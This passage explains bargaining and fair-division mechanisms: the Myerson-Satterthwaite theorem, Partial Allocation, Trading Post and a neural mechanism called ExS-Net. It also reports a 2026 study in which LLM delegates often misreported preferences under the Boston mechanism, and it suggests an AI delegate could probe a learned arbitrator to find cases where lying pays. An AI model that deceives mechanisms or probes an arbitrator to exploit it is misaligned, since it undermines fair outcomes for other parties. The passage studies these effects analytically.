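Suppose Ana owns a patent that Ben wants to buy. It is worth between 0 and 100 units to each of them, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If there is no sale, Ana keeps the patent, so its value to her is also her fallback. If she exaggerates that value, she overstates her fallback.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that without an outside subsidy, no rule for such a sale can meet all of these conditions:

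- Efficiency: the patent changes hands whenever it is worth more to Ben than to Ana.
- Honesty: each of them does best on average by reporting their true value, provided the other does too.
- Voluntary participation: neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value is.

This kind of honesty is easier to achieve than the kind a truthful mechanism provides, where telling the truth is best whatever the other person reports. But it is still incompatible with the other two conditions.

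The theorem covers haggling as well as formal rules. Suppose Ana and Ben haggle in some way that has an equilibrium. A neutral party could instead ask each of them for their value in confidence, work out what they would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If Ana could gain by lying to the neutral party, she could also have gained by haggling as though she had a different value, so the haggling would not have been in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every negotiation therefore gives the same result as some honest rule. An AI mediator can't get around the theorem by running the talks more cleverly, but it might if it had its own evidence of what the patent is worth to each side.

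Making honest reporting the best choice can require an outside subsidy. Suppose Ben pays the value Ana reports, and Ana receives the value Ben reports. Neither can change their own price by lying, so a lie could only cause a sale they would regret or prevent one they would want. But if the patent is worth 40 to Ana and 70 to Ben, he pays 40, she receives 70, and someone else must supply the other 30. If all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the subsidy averages 16.7 units per negotiation, which is as much as the sale is worth to the two of them on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

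### The best feasible rule

Without a subsidy, the best rule for this example allows a sale only if the patent is worth at least 25 units more to Ben than to Ana. The price is the sum of their values plus 50, all divided by three. If the patent is worth 40 to Ana and 70 to Ben, they trade at 53.3. If it is worth 40 to Ana and 60 to Ben, the rule forbids the sale, although any price between 40 and 60 would benefit them both.

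This rule captures about 84% of the possible gains, an average of 14.1 units out of 16.7. It blocks 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a simple form of haggling does as well as the honest rule. Ana and Ben each name a price at the same time, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, Ana asks for 51.7 if the patent is worth 40 to her, and Ben offers 48.3 if it is worth 60 to him. They fail to trade because both exaggerate. The honest rule produces no extra deals, because it blocks the same sales, but it saves Ana and Ben from having to work out how much to exaggerate.

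A neutral third party who wants honesty to be each side's best choice, whatever the other does, can announce a price of 50 and let either side refuse. In the example, this captures 75% of the possible gains. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) recounts a result by McAfee that a fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains whenever the buyer's median value is above the seller's and the price lies between the two medians. Without a condition like this, a fixed price can capture almost nothing.

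The best rule under which honesty is optimal only on average has a more general guarantee. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it always captures at least half of the possible gains if the two values are independent, and that no higher figure holds in every case. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) reaches the same figure for markets that match buyers with sellers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade becomes almost efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A dispute between two people lacks the competition that discourages exaggeration in large markets.

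The theorem also assumes that the possible values form continuous, overlapping ranges. Suppose instead that the patent is worth either 10 or 40 to Ana, and either 0 or 30 to Ben. A fixed price of 20 is then honest, voluntary and efficient, because they both accept it exactly when the patent is worth more to Ben than to Ana. A neutral who can narrow down the possible values, for instance by checking accounts, may avoid the loss.

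### Paying for honesty with discarded goods

Money can't be used to reward honesty if the parties aren't allowed to pay each other, as when teams in a company share computers. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a truthful mechanism for such cases, called Partial Allocation. It divides goods that people can split into any proportions, as follows:

1. Everyone reports their preferences, and the neutral finds the division with the largest product of payoffs, as under the Nash solution.
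2. For each party, the neutral works out how the others would divide everything if that party were absent.
3. The neutral multiplies together the others' payoffs with the party present, then does the same with the party absent, and divides the first product by the second. The result is a fraction between 0 and 1, which is smaller if the party's presence costs the others more.
4. The party receives that fraction of everything it got in step 1, and the neutral discards the rest.

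With two parties, whoever remains in step 2 gets everything. In the two-party version in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2018), each party keeps a fraction of its share in the Nash division. That fraction equals the other party's payoff in the Nash division, on a scale where having everything is worth 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing coffee and tea again, with stronger tastes than before. All the coffee is worth 0.8 to Ana and all the tea 0.2, while Ben's values are the reverse. The Nash division gives her the coffee and him the tea, so each has 0.8. Under Partial Allocation, the neutral gives each of them only 80% of that share and throws the rest away, so each ends up with 0.64.

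Suppose Ana tries the trick that worked under the Nash solution and claims that tea is worth twice as much to her as coffee. The Nash division again adds a quarter of the tea to her coffee, which raises the true value of her bundle from 0.8 to 0.85. But Ben's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so she keeps only 60% of her bundle. She ends up with 0.51 instead of 0.64.

No other lie would help her either. Her final payoff is the true value of her bundle, multiplied by Ben's reported payoff with her present and divided by his payoff with her absent. She can't change that last number by what she reports, so she wants the division that maximizes her true value times Ben's reported payoff. The neutral will choose that division if she reports the truth. The same argument works for any number of parties. Cole and colleagues describe the discarded goods as a kind of payment by each party for the loss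 its bundle causes the others.

The basic proof assumes that half of a bundle is worth half as much as the whole. It therefore covers parties that lie about which goods they want, but doesn't directly cover parties that hide their aversion to risk. The neutral also has to decide how much weight to give each party, because nobody would answer honestly if asked.

### What honesty costs

Partial Allocation is at its worst in a dispute like the one over the frozen account. Ana and Ben want the same single good, so the Nash division gives them half each. Each then keeps half of that share, or 25 units out of 100, and the neutral destroys the remaining 50. The waste achieves nothing, because two people who only want more money have no tastes to lie about. An even split would keep their reports just as honest.

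The same loss occurs with several goods if two people have identical tastes. Securing honesty under this rule causes the greatest loss where interests conflict most, which is also where the parties can find the fewest mutually useful trades.

With more than two parties, the loss can be slightly larger. If ten people want the same good, each keeps about 39% of what the Nash division would give them. Cole and colleagues prove that, for any number of parties with equal weights, the fraction never falls below 1/e, or about 37%.

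Other truthful mechanisms could do better, but only up to a point. Cole and colleagues prove that none can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their Nash payoffs in every case, and that the limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows. The argument for two parties runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an estate contains two paintings and a large number of identical chairs. Ana values one painting as much as all the chairs together, and Ben feels the same about the other painting. Counting the chairs as worth 1 in total, each painting is worth 1 to the person who loves it and hardly anything to the other.
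2. Ana could pretend to value every object equally. The Nash division would then give Ben only his painting and Ana everything else, so a rule that guarantees a fraction r of the Nash payoff must give her about r of the rest.
3. Nothing in her report sets her painting apart from the chairs, so she may get a fraction r of it too. Her share would then really be worth r for the painting and r for the chairs.
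4. To keep her honest, the rule must give her at least 2r when she tells the truth, and the same goes for Ben. But the whole estate can provide only 3 units of value, so 4r cannot be more than 3.

In narrower settings, people can give up less of their payoff to make honest reporting the best choice. For two people and two goods, Cole and colleagues have a mechanism that guarantees each person about 83% of their Nash payoff. They have another for goods that many people want, motivated by Czechoslovakia's privatization in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Suppose everyone has one token to spend, and let p be the price at which a good just sells out. Dividing p by p rounded up gives a ratio for each good, and everyone gets at least the smallest of these ratios as a share of their Nash payoff. If every price is above 10, that share is at least 10/11,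 or about 91%.

### Tolerating some dishonesty

Ensuring complete honesty reduces the parties' payoffs, so it matters how much harm lies would do. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, report that when parties divide goods like coffee and tea under the Nash-product rule, lying can at most double a party's payoff. They also construct rules between that one and Partial Allocation. A rule halfway between the two limits the gain from lying to 41% and guarantees everyone at least 61% of their Nash payoff. No rule without randomness can keep the gain from lying within 41% and guarantee everyone more than 71% of their Nash payoff.

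Partial Allocation stops being truthful if the parties can influence how the neutral divides the property into lots. For instance, two people sharing a plot of land may describe which parts they value, and one of them can pretend that both sides of a boundary are worth the same to them. For two parties, Bei and colleagues offer another rule under which neither would prefer the other's share, and lying can increase the value of a party's share by at most a third.

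A neutral can also avoid asking the parties about their preferences. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, object that Partial Allocation is unusable in many real settings because it leaves goods unallocated. They study an older procedure called Trading Post, in which each party divides an equal budget of tokens among the goods. Each party then receives a share of each good in proportion to the tokens they spent on it, so nothing is left unallocated.

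In the coffee and tea example, the equilibrium is for Ana to spend 80% of her tokens on coffee and 20% on tea, and for Ben to do the reverse. Each gets 80% of their favourite and 20% of the other good, which is worth 0.68. The payoffs to each person under four rules are:

| Rule | Same single good | Opposite tastes of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product, if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Partial Allocation | 0.25 | 0.64 |
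| Trading Post, in equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Even split of every good | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Trading Post does better than Partial Allocation in both cases. However, Ana has to predict Ben's spending plan to choose her best one, whereas under Partial Allocation she can tell the truth without knowing anything about him. Brânzei and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of Trading Post, the geometric mean of the parties' payoffs (for two parties, the square root of their product) is at least half of the best possible. The Nash-product rule has the same guarantee when people lie freely, provided their values for different goods add up. But if the goods are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, the harm from lying under that rule can grow with the number of people.

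### Mechanisms that a neural network learns

Researchers have also used machine learning to search for rules that keep most of the Nash payoffs while reducing the gain from lying. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example of how someone can gain by lying under proportional fairness, another name for the Nash-product rule. Suppose Ana and Ben share a company's processor time and memory. Ana values all the memory half as much as all the processor time, while Ben values it a quarter as much as the processor time. If both are honest, Ana gets all the memory and 25% of the processor time. If she claims to value the memory just over a quarter as much as the processor time, she still gets all the memory, and her share of the processor time rises to almost 37.5%. This increases her payoff by up to 17%.

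Their system, ExS-Net, is a neural network that uses everyone's reported values and demands to divide each resource. The system discards whatever the network assigns to one imaginary extra party. The researchers trained the network to increase the Nash product while limiting how much each party could gain on average by lying.

In simulations with two parties and two resources, the results were as follows:

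| Rule | Average gain from lying | Nash product | Share of resources handed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.0037 | 0.080 | 57% |
| Partial Allocation | 0 | 0.022 | 26% |
| ExS-Net | 0.0004 | 0.072 | 55% |

Even proportional fairness left much of the stock unused, because the simulated parties often wanted less than was available. ExS-Net handed out almost as much as proportional fairness did and cut the average gain from lying by 89%. With 40 to 60 parties, it cut the gain by 88–96%, and the parties got, on average, over 82% of what proportional fairness would have given them.

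A network like this learns from examples of people's preferences, and people may have lied in those too. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained one version on reports that simulated parties had distorted to exploit proportional fairness, and it performed nearly as well.

The main limitation is that the network restricts only the average gain from lying across many cases similar to its training data, so a party could still gain by lying in a particular dispute. Partial Allocation, by contrast, comes with a proof that covers every case. Someone who could query the network repeatedly might find the cases where lying helps. An AI delegate could do this with little effort, much as Ana could use a simulator to find the largest claim an AI arbitrator would reward. The experiments did not include an adversary of this kind.

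### Whether AI agents tell the truth

A truthful mechanism works as intended only if participants see that honesty is in their interest, and people often do not. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether AI delegates do better. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, which they presented as jobs, high schools or nursery schools. Each applicant's agent knew its true preferences and everyone else's, then submitted a ranking that could differ from the true one. The researchers ran each combination of model, market and preferences 100 times.

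They compared five procedures, including these two:

- Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the one it ranks highest. Those it rejects apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop a provisional match for a better one. No place is final until the end, so an applicant loses nothing by trying a true favourite first.
- Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final at once. An applicant who wastes the first application on an unattainable favourite may find that the second choice has already gone, so it can pay to rank a safer option first.

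The agents behaved much as theory predicts. They often lied under the Boston mechanism, and those that lied tended to get better matches. Under three of the other procedures, they were more honest than people had been in earlier experiments:

| Procedure | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship (applicants choose in random order) | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
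| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gets applicants better places by overriding some of the employers' priorities, but applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. People were more honest under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while the AI agents were less honest. The human figures for random serial dictatorship come from experiments with different instructions, so the comparison between people and AI agents is rougher for that rule.

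Under the remaining procedure, top trading cycles, lying also never helps, but Gemini's agents were in most cases honest only 70–90% of the time. Applicants trade the priority they hold at different places, which is harder to follow than choosing in turn. A proof that lying never helps is therefore not enough to make an AI delegate honest, because the delegate also has to work this out from the description of the rule.

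Hoshino and colleagues noticed that some agents mentioned a mechanism's name and its best strategy, although their instructions included neither. The agents may have been recalling what economists have written about these well-known procedures. If so, delegates might be less honest under a less familiar rule such as Partial Allocation, or under a neural network that nobody can describe in words. The experiment also leaves open what a delegate would do if its principal told it to get the best place by any means.

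The results under the Boston mechanism matter most to someone designing a rule. Many people fail to exploit a rule that rewards lying, so a flawed rule may work tolerably well with them. AI delegates seem more likely to exploit such a rule, which makes truthful mechanisms more valuable when delegates do the reporting.

### Threats and commitments made beforehand

A truthful mechanism ensures that Ana cannot gain by changing her own report, but she can still pressure Ben to change his. Suppose that when they divide the coffee and tea under Partial Allocation, Ben claims that coffee is worthless to him. He still gets 0.64, because the fraction he keeps depends on Ana's payoff. But Ana now keeps all of her coffee and gets 0.8. She could therefore threaten to sue Ben unless he tells this lie. Since lying doesn't reduce his payoff, even a weak threat would be enough, as long as he believed it.

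They could also agree to do this. If Ana claims in return that tea is worthless to her, both get 0.8 and the neutral has nothing to throw away. The proof that honest reporting is the best choice shows only that neither can gain by lying alone, so it doesn't rule out gains from coordinated lies.

In the patent sale, a threat changes what counts as voluntary participation. If Ana can credibly threaten to make Ben 40 units worse off if he refuses to take part, he will accept a rule under which he expects to lose up to 40. The honest and efficient rule was impossible only because it needed a subsidy averaging 16.7 units, which Ben is now willing to cover himself. Both would report their true values, and the patent would be sold whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller did, but the rule would reward extortion because Ben would be paying to avoid harm.

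Partial Allocation removes the advantage of some commitments. Under the Nash solution, Ana could gain by committing to a false report before Ben made his. Under Partial Allocation, if she commits to claiming that tea is worth twice as much to her as coffee, she gets 0.51 instead of 0.64, and Ben still does best by telling the truth.

A commitment by Ana about which settlements she will sign is different, because she can report it truthfully. If she has already bound herself to accept no less than 70 from the frozen account, a rule that prevents false reports won't change what she tells the mediator. A mediator who needs her signature must then offer her at least 70 or let the talks fail.

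An arbitrator could override the commitment only if Ana had agreed to arbitrate. She and Ben could have made sure of that by writing an arbitration clause into their partnership agreement when they founded the firm, before either had a reason to commit to a position.
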